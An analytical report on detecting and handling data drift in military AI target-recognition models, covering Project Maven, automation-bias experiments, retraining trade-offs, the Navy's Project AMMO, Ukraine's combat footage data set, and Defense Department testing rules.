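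The bigger disagreement is over what users thought of it. That month, Allen (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that military intelligence users strongly praised the technology. In Manson's account, the special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. She said in an interview, Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), that the early algorithms mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings, and labelled a cloud as a school bus, and that users were furious.

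Different users may have had different opinions, but Manson's account probably deserves more weight because she interviewed hundreds of people over a longer period. The 2017 articles appeared within weeks of the deployment, and one of them relied heavily on the general in charge. It's unclear whether the operators disconnected the software before or after the six updates. If it was after, the improvement to 80% wasn't enough to keep them using it.

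The team responded by sending skilled drone analysts to show the operators how the software could help. In one early success during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

### The correction button

By May 2018 the interface had a "train AI" button. If the software mislabelled something, such as a palm tree as a person, an analyst could press the button to save the frames just before and after that moment. The team then took the clip out of the theatre, relabelled it and sent it to the developer, who retrained the algorithm. Floyd said an updated version could be back in the field in a day or less.

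Some of the project's best labellers were airmen waiting for orders or security clearances. Floyd describes the analyst flagging an error but doesn't mention any way to record what the object really was. If there was none, a newcomer far from the mission may have had to identify the object from the clip, without the analyst's knowledge of the area.

Allen writes that before the deployment, developers shared early versions with people who knew drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State, and their feedback quickly showed the developers when they were on the wrong track. The button later made such feedback part of ordinary work and tied each complaint to a particular piece of video.

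A count of button presses could also serve as a simple drift alarm. If analysts normally flag 20 of every 1,000 detections they review and the rate climbs to 60, something has probably changed. A falling count is harder to interpret. The model may have improved, or the analysts may be too busy to press the button or no longer believe that anyone acts on it. Operators who disconnect the software send no corrections, so in a report that lists only corrections they look the same as users of a perfect model. Reports therefore also need to include the number of detections people reviewed and the hours the model was switched on.

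The interface also let users choose an algorithm suited to their region and set the confidence threshold with a slider. Floyd said that some operators might want to see only detections scored at 80% or higher, while others might go down to 20% to catch things they would otherwise miss. These different settings make shifts harder to compare. A night crew working at 20% will see far more false alarms than a day crew at 80%, even though both use the same model on the same kind of video. Unless the log includes the slider setting, a supervisor could easily attribute the difference to drift or darkness.

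### Soldiers and developers in the 18th Airborne Corps

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps built its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progress from basic simulations to live fire against practice targets. Engineers from the software companies worked beside soldiers and marines, taught them to use the system and recorded which features helped or frustrated users. Palantir engineers also accompanied the corps on deployments abroad. Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers soon saw whether a change had worked.

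Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm's performance get worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could do better, so they worked repeatedly with the developers until it improved across different weather conditions. On other occasions, operators who noticed a loss of accuracy switched the algorithms off.

Neither story includes a date or an accuracy figure, and both come from interviews with people who had helped build the system and were proud of it. The weather case is good evidence that users can notice a decline and get it fixed, but it doesn't show how many declines they missed, because interviewees can't describe declines they never noticed.

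Exercises also make errors easier to see than operations do. The organisers of a live-fire exercise know where they put the practice targets, so they can tell when the model has missed one. In an operation, there is no complete list of enemy targets to check the model's output against. The program also hired a contractor, MORSE Corp, to test the software continuously, which gave the corps a separate check on its users' impressions.

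Switching off a failing algorithm is sensible, but it gets harder as a unit comes to depend on the software. The corps's targeting cell has only about 20 people, too few to search the same ground by eye if it turns the detector off. A commander with so few people may reasonably prefer a poor detector to none, so the cell may keep using a model that its own analysts distrust.

### Errors that people can and cannot see

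Whether a person notices an error depends mostly on whether anyone looks at the image, and on how wrong the label looks.

| Error | What the analyst sees | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cloud labelled as a school bus | An absurd label | A glance at the image |
| A T-72 labelled as a T-90 | A plausible label | A specialist or another source |
| A good decoy labelled as a launcher | A convincing launcher | Another sensor, or evidence from the ground |
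| A launcher missed in video that someone is watching | A launcher with no box | A search outside the boxes |
| A launcher missed in footage that nobody watches | Nothing | A search of randomly chosen footage |
| A slow rise in false alarms | A slightly worse shift than usual | Records from many shifts |

The most obvious errors, such as mistaking a cloud for a target, are often the least dangerous because nobody is likely to order a strike on them. But absurd mistakes do the most damage to users' trust and produce most of the complaints, so developers who work from complaints will tend to fix them first. The quickest fix is to raise the confidence threshold, which removes many false alarms but also hides some real targets. Complaints would then fall while recall got worse, and everyone involved could believe that the model had improved.

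Unwatched footage was a problem long before Maven. Allen wrote in 2017 that most of the data from US drone sensors disappeared without anyone looking at it, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of what one drone collected. Manson told Bateman about five people who watched a single feed all day and still missed a lot. A detector that finds 60% of the launchers in footage nobody would have watched is a clear gain.

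The detector's misses follow a different pattern from human ones, though. A tired analyst may overlook a launcher one day and spot it the next, but a model with fixed weights that can't recognise a launcher under new netting will probably miss every launcher under that netting, on every flight. If analysts look only where the model has drawn a box, they may never see those launchers, and so have no reason to suspect that the netting exists.

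People can miss a slow decline even when they review every detection. Suppose each analyst reviews 40 detections a shift, and precision starts at 80% and falls by one percentage point a week. The analyst sees about 8 false alarms per shift at first and 12 after ten weeks. The number varies by two or three from shift to shift by chance, so an increase of 0.4 a week is too small to notice. An analyst who joins in the tenth week will think 12 false alarms per shift is normal.

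Pooled records show the decline much sooner. If the unit logs 20 such shifts, it has 800 reviewed detections a week, with about 160 false alarms in the first week and 192 four weeks later. That difference of 32 is about twice what chance would typically produce. The unit would therefore have a reasonable warning after about a month, provided the analysts' logged decisions are right.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

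"Automation bias" is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. The opposite, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it's reliable, is called "algorithm aversion". *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two Patriot missile accidents in 2003, in which failures in the system's automated tracking and identification and a habit of defaulting to its automated settings contributed to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the American cruiser Vincennes as the opposite case. In its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

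To study both tendencies, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task resembling a targeting analyst's. Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds per picture and features were partly or completely hidden.

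In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether its advice was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch. In a control condition, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

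Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, so it would have disagreed with the participant's first answer in about half of those rounds. If participants rarely switched after advice that agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

People with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated that people with the least background would switch 20% of the time, those with a little more 25%, and those with the most 16%. They attribute this pattern to wariness among people who know nothing about AI and overconfidence among those who know a little.

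People who were better at the task also switched less. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The skilled group also paid more attention to the adviser's record, switching about 20% of the time for a well-tested algorithm and 16% for one still in testing. If this holds for analysts, a unit that lets its people's recognition skills fade will find it harder to question the model.

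These rates mix good advice with bad, however, so switching was not always a mistake. The 2026 study separates the two. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer.

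Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Both percentages appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Cadets also switched answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI.

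Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44% for cadets and 45% for the public, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because they counted correct advice as rejected whenever a participant didn't switch answers. The 516 cadet trials are about as many as 236 people would have had in the easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, so the 44% probably includes many cadets who didn't switch because they already had the right answer.

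The cadets' better result may come from their training, as the researchers suggest, but the study can't establish that. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, though the difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Its subjects were cadets, who are still students, so the results may not carry over to an analyst who has worked with one model for a year. A classroom test can't reproduce the fourteenth hour of a shift or the knowledge that a strike depends on the answer. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert,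 and these errors matter most when a drifting model starts to miss launchers.

A long period of good performance may make operators more likely to miss errors caused by drift. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in the 2026 paper, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A model that has been right all summer may therefore get the least scrutiny in the first weeks of snow.

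### Whether human review catches drift

The argument for using people as a safeguard is that they have information the model lacks. An analyst may know that a friendly unit moved into a valley last night, that an intercepted message mentioned a convoy, or that an object in the sky can't be a school bus. People also adapt without retraining, so they can still recognise a truck painted black and white. In the documented cases, users noticed strange labels in the first deployment, poor performance in changing weather, and the models' failure to recognise tanks in Ukrainian snow. Developers then improved the models each time.

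Those were mostly large or obvious failures, and the users had developers nearby. The users also had reason to be suspicious because the software was new or had just been moved to a new place. None of the cases involves a trusted model that gradually got worse in a familiar theatre.

Review can also turn into routine approval. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A second each might have been enough if the detections were clear pictures of tanks in a column, so speed alone doesn't prove that the officer was careless. The worry is that the officer would have gone at the same pace through a batch with decoys in it.

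The volume of work has grown since then. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and about 5,000 afterwards. Manson told the outlet that the steps before a commander's decision now happen so fast that people are losing the ability to check them. She told Bateman that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

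If a proper check takes five minutes (an assumed figure), checking 1,000 targets a day takes about 83 hours of work, or 10 people on eight-hour shifts. Checking 5,000 a day takes about 417 hours, or 52 people. If there are still only 10 people, they have about one minute for each target. Language models can speed up the paperwork and the search for related reports, which may leave analysts more time to look at images, but they don't make a vision model more accurate in snow.

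The military may well have enough reviewers, since the platform has over 100,000 users. Public accounts don't say how many users check detections, how long each check takes or how often they reject a detection, so the claim that review has become a formality is unproven, as is the official assurance that people remain in control. Reports of very short reviews can also be wrong. Early reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that generates targeting recommendations, said operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong, and say the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

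That distinction helps identify the cause of an error. If a headquarters sets a low standard for approval or orders its staff to trust the model, even well-trained analysts with no automation bias of their own will pass bad detections. Better training wouldn't help much, and the headquarters would have to change its rules or its pace.

Checks made after a strike can expose errors that reviewers missed, but these checks may also be getting weaker. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon has sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons systems and assessing the risk of civilian harm. The staff who do this work don't normally review a detector's output during a shift, but investigating what a strike hit is one of the few ways to get ground truth about targets in enemy territory. With fewer investigators, fewer mistaken labels will be found.

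### When analysts see the model's answer first

Automation bias also makes analysts' decisions a less reliable record of the model's accuracy. An analyst who sees a box marked "missile launcher, 0.82" judges whether the label is acceptable instead of working out what is in the picture. If the picture shows a blurred shape under netting, the analyst can easily accept a label they would not have chosen themselves.

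Let p be the model's true precision and a the share of its false detections that analysts wrongly accept. If they accept every real detection, the precision in their records is

Recorded precision = p + a × (1 − p)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 detections are real, and analysts who have seen the label accept all of those and 40% of the 300 false ones. The records then show 820 correct detections, for a precision of 82%, when the true figure is 70%.

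The bias also hides change. If true precision drops to 50% and a stays at 40%, recorded precision drops from 82% to 70%, so a loss of 20 points looks like one of 12. If the analysts also become more hurried, and a rises to 64%, recorded precision is

50% + 64% × 50% = 82%

The record hasn't changed, although half of the detections are now false. These figures are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever the workload rises while the data drifts, as could easily occur in a new offensive in a new season.

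The mistaken approvals can do further damage if developers use them as training labels, because the next version of the model will learn from rocks marked as launchers. If analysts check only the model's boxes, the labels will also omit every target it missed, so they will provide no information about those misses for training or scoring a model.

A unit can measure this bias with blind second review. It gives a random sample of images to a second analyst, who marks any targets without seeing the model's box, label or score, or the first analyst's decision. The unit then compares the two analysts' answers, and a third person with access to other intelligence settles the disagreements.

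The sample has to include images in which the model found nothing. Otherwise the second analyst will know that the model flagged something in every image, and will keep searching until a shape looks suspicious. The unit may also find missed targets in the images without detections, though it needs many such images to estimate recall.

In the same example, suppose that blind reviewers wrongly accept only 10% of the false detections. They would measure precision at 73% before the drift and 55% after it, while the ordinary records would stay at 82%. About 41 independently reviewed detections would usually be enough to notice that change, according to the formula for checking a fall in precision. Reviewing them would take about two hours at three minutes each, plus the time for the images in which the model found nothing.

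A unit could also, more simply, ask analysts to record their own answer before the software reveals the model's. Both aircraft experiments did this, so the researchers could tell when advice had changed someone's mind. Doing it for a small random share of detections would show how often analysts change a right answer to a wrong one, and whether they do so more in busy weeks. It might not improve final decisions. Neither experiment tested that, because neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first. People who have committed to an answer may also be slower to accept a good correction.

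Blind reviewers also make mistakes. They would probably have missed the person in the bushes whom Maven detected during the raid, and a rule that the human answer always overrides the model's would have recorded a correct detection as false. Two analysts looking at the same picture can also both mistake an inflatable launcher for a real one, and it might take another sensor or someone on the ground to expose the decoy.

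## How models are retrained, re-tested or restricted

A unit that suspects drift has to decide what to do with the model before it knows what is wrong. Retraining takes days at best and often months. In the meantime the unit can warn its users, hide low-confidence detections, stop using the model in some conditions, return to an earlier version or switch it off.

### Choosing a response

Confirming a loss of accuracy against ground truth can take months, but engineers can rule out some causes in an hour. They can run the installed model on stored test images. Its weights are fixed, so the results should match those from acceptance testing. If they don't, the likely cause is a wrong file or setting, which retraining would not fix. If they match, engineers can check whether the new video differs in resolution, colour format or compression.

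Warning users takes almost no effort, but the warning has to be specific enough to act on. Analysts who read "the model is missing launchers in snow" know to search outside the model's detection boxes, which they would not learn from "accuracy may be reduced."

The other responses all trade missed targets against false alarms. In an invented example, an area holds 100 launchers, 50 in clear weather and 50 in snow. The model finds 40 of those in clear weather, with 10 false alarms, and 15 of those in snow, with 45 false alarms. The table counts only what the model finds, though analysts would find some launchers on their own.

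| Response | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Time to take effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep using the model, with a warning | 55 | 45 | 55 | Minutes |
| Raise the confidence threshold everywhere | 36 | 64 | 12 | Minutes |
| Raise it only in snow | 46 | 54 | 20 | Minutes |
| Use the model only in clear weather | 40 | 60 | 10 | Minutes |
| Retrain | 73 | 27 | 26 | Days to months |
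| Withdraw the model | 0 | 100 | 0 | Minutes |

Limiting the model to clear weather here finds more launchers with fewer false alarms than raising the confidence threshold everywhere, though raising the threshold is the easiest change. A higher threshold hides good detections in clear weather, even though the problem exists only in snow, and it still lets through the model's high-confidence errors.

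A unit with spare analysts might reasonably keep the model running with a warning, because that finds the most launchers until a retrained model is ready. A headquarters that approves a target every few seconds shouldn't do this, because half of the detections would be false.

If the model is limited to clear weather, it no longer searches ground that contains 50 launchers. Someone has to cover that ground with radar or by eye, and the shared map should show it as unsearched. Otherwise a commander may see no detections there and assume there are no launchers.

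Returning to an earlier version of a model helps if the trouble began with an update, but will probably do no good if it began with a change in conditions, such as the first snow. The unit also needs to have kept the earlier version, along with a record of its training data and test results. In GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’*, Haase, a Navy program manager, says the service will need "a fleet of models" and registries to track them.

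Withdrawing a model makes sense when false detections could lead to a wrongful strike and nobody has time to check them. The unit can still run the model with its detections hidden from analysts, so that engineers can later compare them with ground truth.

Retraining isn't always the right fix. If the only change is that launchers have become rarer, the developers can correct the confidence scores for the new rate without changing the weights. If the enemy has put out decoys that look exactly like launchers, retraining on more pictures from the same camera won't help the model tell them apart, and the unit needs a thermal or radar sensor.

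### From new imagery to a new version

To retrain a model, engineers first choose images that analysts have corrected, plus a random sample to include some of the errors analysts missed. Before training starts, they should set aside all the images from some flights for testing, so that near-identical frames don't end up in both the training and test sets.

People then label the images. At two minutes each, 5,000 images take about 167 hours, or roughly two working days for ten people. Hard cases take longer, because a labeller who can't tell a launcher from a decoy needs evidence from another source.

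Retraining usually starts from the current weights, which takes less data and computing time than starting afresh. Engineers then convert the model to run on the computer it will use, which on a drone may be a small chip. They often round the weights to save space, and this can change some detections. They should therefore test the converted model, which is the version the drone will carry.

Regression tests run the old and new versions on the same labelled images, sorted by condition. Small losses in recall or precision can take hundreds of real targets per condition to detect. Using the same images reduces that number, because testers can concentrate on the targets that only one version found. The comparison isn't possible for conditions that nobody has filmed.

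A cautious release starts in the background or with one unit. Engineers then have to add snowy images to the drift monitor's reference data, or it will keep raising alarms about snow that the new version can handle. They also have to revisit confidence thresholds, because the new version's scores differ. If an analyst has always hidden detections below 0.80, the same setting may now hide many more, or far fewer.

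### Gains that cost accuracy elsewhere

A neural network uses the same weights for every condition. When engineers retrain it only on snow, the software changes those weights to reduce errors on snow without accounting for the errors this creates in the desert. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning "catastrophic forgetting".

The simplest protection is to mix in old images and minimise a weighted total:

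Total error = (1 − λ) × error on new images + λ × error on old images

If λ is 0, training ignores the old conditions. If it is close to 1, the model learns little about the new ones. Another method needs no old images during retraining, which is useful if secrecy rules or storage limits have put them out of reach:

Total error = error on new images + c × Σ F_i × (w_i − v_i)²

Here v_i is the old value of a weight, w_i is its new value, and F_i is an estimate of how much the model's performance in the old conditions depends on that weight. The formula penalizes changes to important weights more than changes to the others, and c sets the overall strength of the penalty. Engineers have to estimate F_i while they still have the old images.

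Neither method guarantees a model that is better in all conditions. A white lump beside a track may well be a covered launcher in winter but is more likely to be a boulder in summer. If the model's input shows only the lump and nothing that indicates the season, the model has to classify it the same way in both, so a change that makes it more accurate in winter can make it less accurate in summer.

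The earlier snow example shows how an update can look like a success and still do harm. The old version was 80% accurate in clear weather and 30% in snow. Suppose retraining changes these figures to 74% and 70%. If half the images are snowy, overall accuracy rises from 55% to 72%. If only a tenth are, it falls from 75% to about 74%. The old version is better whenever snowy images make up less than 13% of the total, so a unit that installs the new version in January should probably switch back in spring.

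Keeping a separate model for each condition avoids this trade-off. But each model has fewer training images and needs its own testing, and the software or the operator has to choose the right one when a drone flies out of the snow.

### Synthetic images

Developers who lack pictures of a target can make them. They might render a computer model of a launcher under new netting, paste it into real drone footage, or add artificial snow to summer scenes. The software records where it placed the launcher, so the labels are exact without hand labelling. Developers can also produce angles and weather that no drone has filmed.

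A model trained on synthetic images may learn to recognise the rendering instead of the target. If every launcher in the training set is synthetic and every background is real, the model may be able to identify launchers by their slightly sharp edges or a wrong shadow. It would then score almost perfectly on more synthetic images and fail on real ones. Developers can reduce this risk by adding synthetic trucks, rocks and empty netting, so that an artificial edge no longer indicates a target.

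Synthetic images also contain only what their makers thought of. If engineers simulate netting that hangs flat and the enemy props it up on poles, the new training may not help. Tests on real footage in the Swedish drone experiment showed that altered images improved recall but made the bounding boxes less accurate. A fair test of synthetic images compares a model trained with them to one trained without them, using the same real images.

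### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the best-documented American effort to update target-recognition models quickly. Its models search sonar images from underwater drones for mines, and face much the same problem as Maven's models do on land. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that a sandy seabed differs from a rocky one, and that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the bottom off Hawaii. Navy SBIR's research notice *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* describes existing systems as built for uniform seabeds with few animals, and unable to separate targets from the clutter that animals cause.

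The Navy started the project in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Five companies supplied the tools. According to the unit's catalogue entry, *Arize Ai — AMMO*, the tools had to monitor models after deployment, get data off the vehicles, retrain models, convert them for particular hardware, and validate them before redeployment. Arize's software groups similar data so that developers can spot new kinds of target faster.

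Before AMMO, a finished model could sit unused for months because software updates followed the drones' maintenance schedule, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by the company whose platform ties the project's tools together. The project separated the two schedules. The Navy can now send a new model to a drone by remote link when the drone surfaces, whereas crews previously had to take the drone out of the water.

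The main trial was an exercise in autumn 2023. The Navy collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and operators received the updated versions, an officer said in a statement reported by ExecutiveBiz. The published time savings differ slightly:

| Who reported it | What became faster | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg, from a Defense Innovation Unit official | Deploying models | 6 months | Under a week |
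| ExecutiveBiz, from the Defense Innovation Unit | Updating models | Not given | 97% less time |
| Domino Data Lab | Deploying models | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab | Retraining models | 12 months | 6 days |

Six days is about 3% of six months, so the first three rows probably describe the same result, and perhaps the same exercise. It's unclear whether Domino's two six-day figures cover the same six days or add up to twelve.

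If most of the old six months was spent waiting for maintenance, the Navy could have saved that time without cutting any tests. The retraining figure is harder to judge because none of these accounts gives the testing time within the old year or the new six days. The AMMO workflow does include performance validation and model lineage (a record of where each version came from), according to a Navy briefing by Captain Cameron Chen.

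None of these accounts gives the models' accuracy before and after an update. The officials told Bloomberg that AI had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, and that missions had become two days shorter with 10 fewer sailors. Those savings come mostly from having a detector at all, not from updating it. In Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, the task force commander said that the Navy could update models quickly "while simultaneously remaining confident in their performance". He may have had good test results to support this. Publishing the number of practice mines that the old and new versions found on the same seabed would show whether his confidence was justified.

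A $16.5 million award in 2025 began to widen the project beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In late April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, it gave Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone (2026) reports in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* that the software lets the Navy monitor models in the field, identify failures and push out corrections. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. The example was hypothetical and the Navy had no immediate comment, so it isn't publicly known whether retrained models have found any mines in the strait.

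Other Navy programs are trying the same approach. At the RIMPAC exercise in summer 2026, Lockheed Martin and the Navy demonstrated a submarine-hunting sonar system that can be retrained quickly, according to Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026).

Models are probably easier to update quickly for mine hunting than for land targeting. A mine on the seabed usually stays where it is, so the Navy can send a diver or a second vehicle to check a detection and use the result as a reliable label. Sailors also review the images before anyone declares a shipping lane clear. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, which makes a detection harder to check. Six days is therefore closer to a best case for Maven than a forecast.

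### Ukraine's front-line footage

Ukraine has a supply of fresh combat footage that the Navy lacks. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers to describe how the country uses this footage.

The team behind the main data set, called Avengers, had to deal with drift in its first year. In 2022 it trained models on video from fixed cameras along major roads used by Russian columns. Then Russian forces left northern Ukraine, vehicles stopped moving freely in most areas, and the models became less useful. The drone footage that replaced the road video showed vehicles from many heights and angles and at different resolutions.

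The team rebuilt its data because more retraining on road video would not have helped. It wrote labelling rules that cover season and resolution, so a developer can select winter images or footage from one type of camera. It also built a validation set that does not overlap with the training data. The set shows a given tank with different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets, so a developer can check whether a model handles the disguises crews use.

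Avengers and outside teams train many small models, each for a particular source such as one type of drone. Bondar reports that these have been much more accurate on drone footage than a single large model, and they run on cheap chips. Engineers retrain them often to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but Bondar doesn't say how often or give their accuracy before and after an update. The most specific timing is for Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by sound. When a new drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings for training, and then updates all its stations remotely. That week covers only data collection, which suggests that collecting data can become the slowest step once software updates are easy.

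In March 2026 Ukraine announced that it would let allies train drone software on its data, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that developers can work with constantly updated footage without direct access to the sensitive databases. In August the Defence Ministry opened the platform, now called Avengers Labs, to Ukrainian companies. The collection contains five million frames, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames of drone footage*. Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

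Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its AI detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time during video analysis. This sounds like recall, but the ministry may mean 70% of the targets that human reviewers found, which would leave out anything that both people and software missed. Like Maven's 60%, the figure doesn't cover false alarms, and it doesn't show how much retraining contributed.

Allies that train models on Ukrainian data could still end up with gaps in coverage. The UK is considering using data from Ukraine's Avengers Labs for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). Millions of pictures of Russian equipment in Ukraine should help a British model in eastern Europe, but they are much less useful for preparing it for a jungle or a desert. A validation set from the same front wouldn't reveal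 the problem.

### Fast updates or full re-testing

The argument for updating models quickly is that delay keeps a failing model in use. An enemy can repaint its trucks in an afternoon, and may repaint them again before a thoroughly tested update arrives. Maven's team updated its first algorithm six times in about eight days in 2017, and the Navy has since made speed an official goal. Its 2026 strategy measures progress by "Mean Time to Effect", the time needed to turn sensor data into a result in the field.

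The argument for full re-testing is that any release can introduce new faults. If every update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious one, a force that updates weekly has a 65% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.98⁵²). Frequent updates also make users' experience with the model less useful. An analyst who has learned that the model confuses fuel trucks with launchers may keep checking for that error after an update has fixed it, and miss a new one.

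How long to test a new version depends partly on how quickly a unit would notice a fault after release. In an invented example, 10 launchers a day appear in snow. The old version finds 3 of them and the new one 7, so during a two-week test the unit misses 56 launchers that the new version would have found. But the new version may have a hidden fault that halves recall in clear weather from 80% to 40%. With 20 launchers a day in clear weather, the fault would make the unit miss 8 more a day, or 240 if it took 30 days to notice. If the test is certain to catch the fault, the delay is worth it when the chance of a fault is above 56/240, or 23%. If good monitoring would expose the fault within a week, the unit would miss at most 56 more launchers, and the delay is not worth it at any realistic chance of a fault.

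This calculation counts only missed launchers. Finding a few more launchers doesn't make up for a false detection that leads to a strike on a school bus, so a commander could insist on the two weeks even when the calculation favours release.

Developers can avoid some of the conflict between frequent updates and thorough testing by separating the quick tests from the slow ones. At 50 images a second, a computer can run a new version on 100,000 stored images in about half an hour, so even a team that updates daily has no good reason to skip regression tests. The slow parts are gathering ground truth in the new condition, trying the model with real users and getting security approval. Developers also have to replace some of the stored images from time to time, because otherwise, after dozens of updates, they will have picked versions that happen to suit that particular collection.

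A limited release can provide most of the benefit early. In the example, the unit could use the new version only in snow and keep the old one in clear weather while testing continues. It would find the 4 extra launchers a day, and the fault would not affect its clear-weather searches. It would still need a quick check for false alarms in snow, where the new version has the shortest record.

The right amount of testing also depends on what happens to a wrong detection. AMMO's images go to sailors, who can reject a fish trap that the model has labelled as a mine. The Ukrainian ministry describes using models trained on its data in unmanned systems that enter an area, find a target by themselves and act on their mission instructions. No analyst reviews those detections, so a fault that would only waste a sailor's time could send a weapon at the wrong vehicle. An update for such a system needs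 much more thorough testing before release, even if the model is the same.

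## What Defense Department guidance requires after fielding

The US military's strictest rules on monitoring and re-testing apply to weapons, especially those that can select targets by themselves. Maven gives people information for their decisions and probably falls outside these rules. The main rule on data drift in Maven's vision models is in a 2024 testing manual, which requires programs to plan for drift but lets them decide how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

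### Rules and advice

Three documents contain most of the department's policy on models in use. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, in which testers try out a system with its intended users in realistic conditions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is for government teams that test systems during development, and it also summarises the test frameworks of CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office.

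Only some of this guidance is binding. According to slides by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, directives, instructions and manuals set out what the department's organisations have to do, and guidebooks explain how. A program therefore has to do what the manual says it "must" do, but it would break no rule by ignoring the developmental guidebook's statement that changes in a fielded model's performance "must be detected and evaluated".

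The directive still appears to be in force. A September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) lists it among the governing policies, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) refers to it as existing policy. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It belongs to a set of operational testing rules that override conflicting parts of an older instruction, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *DOT&E OT&E/LFT&E Instruction Overview* (2024). CSIAC's slides from mid-2025 list a new instruction on developmental testing as still to come.

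All of these texts could change soon. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered CDAO to align all existing AI policy guidance with a program of faster deployment.

### Weapons

Directive 3000.09 covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. After a weapon's first operational test, the service or agency that owns it must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing. Further changes to the weapon need appropriate tests to make sure critical safety features still work. Retraining a detector should count as such a change, because new weights can alter what the weapon does. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets the standards for collecting data after fielding.

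The monitoring has to show whether the owner needs more tests to have "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. This clause covers false detections better than missed targets. If a drone stops recognising launchers in snow, that failure doesn't cause an unintended engagement, so its owner could conclude that the clause doesn't require a new test. But the same section of the directive opens with the broader aim that weapons should work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, so a cautious owner would probably re-test.

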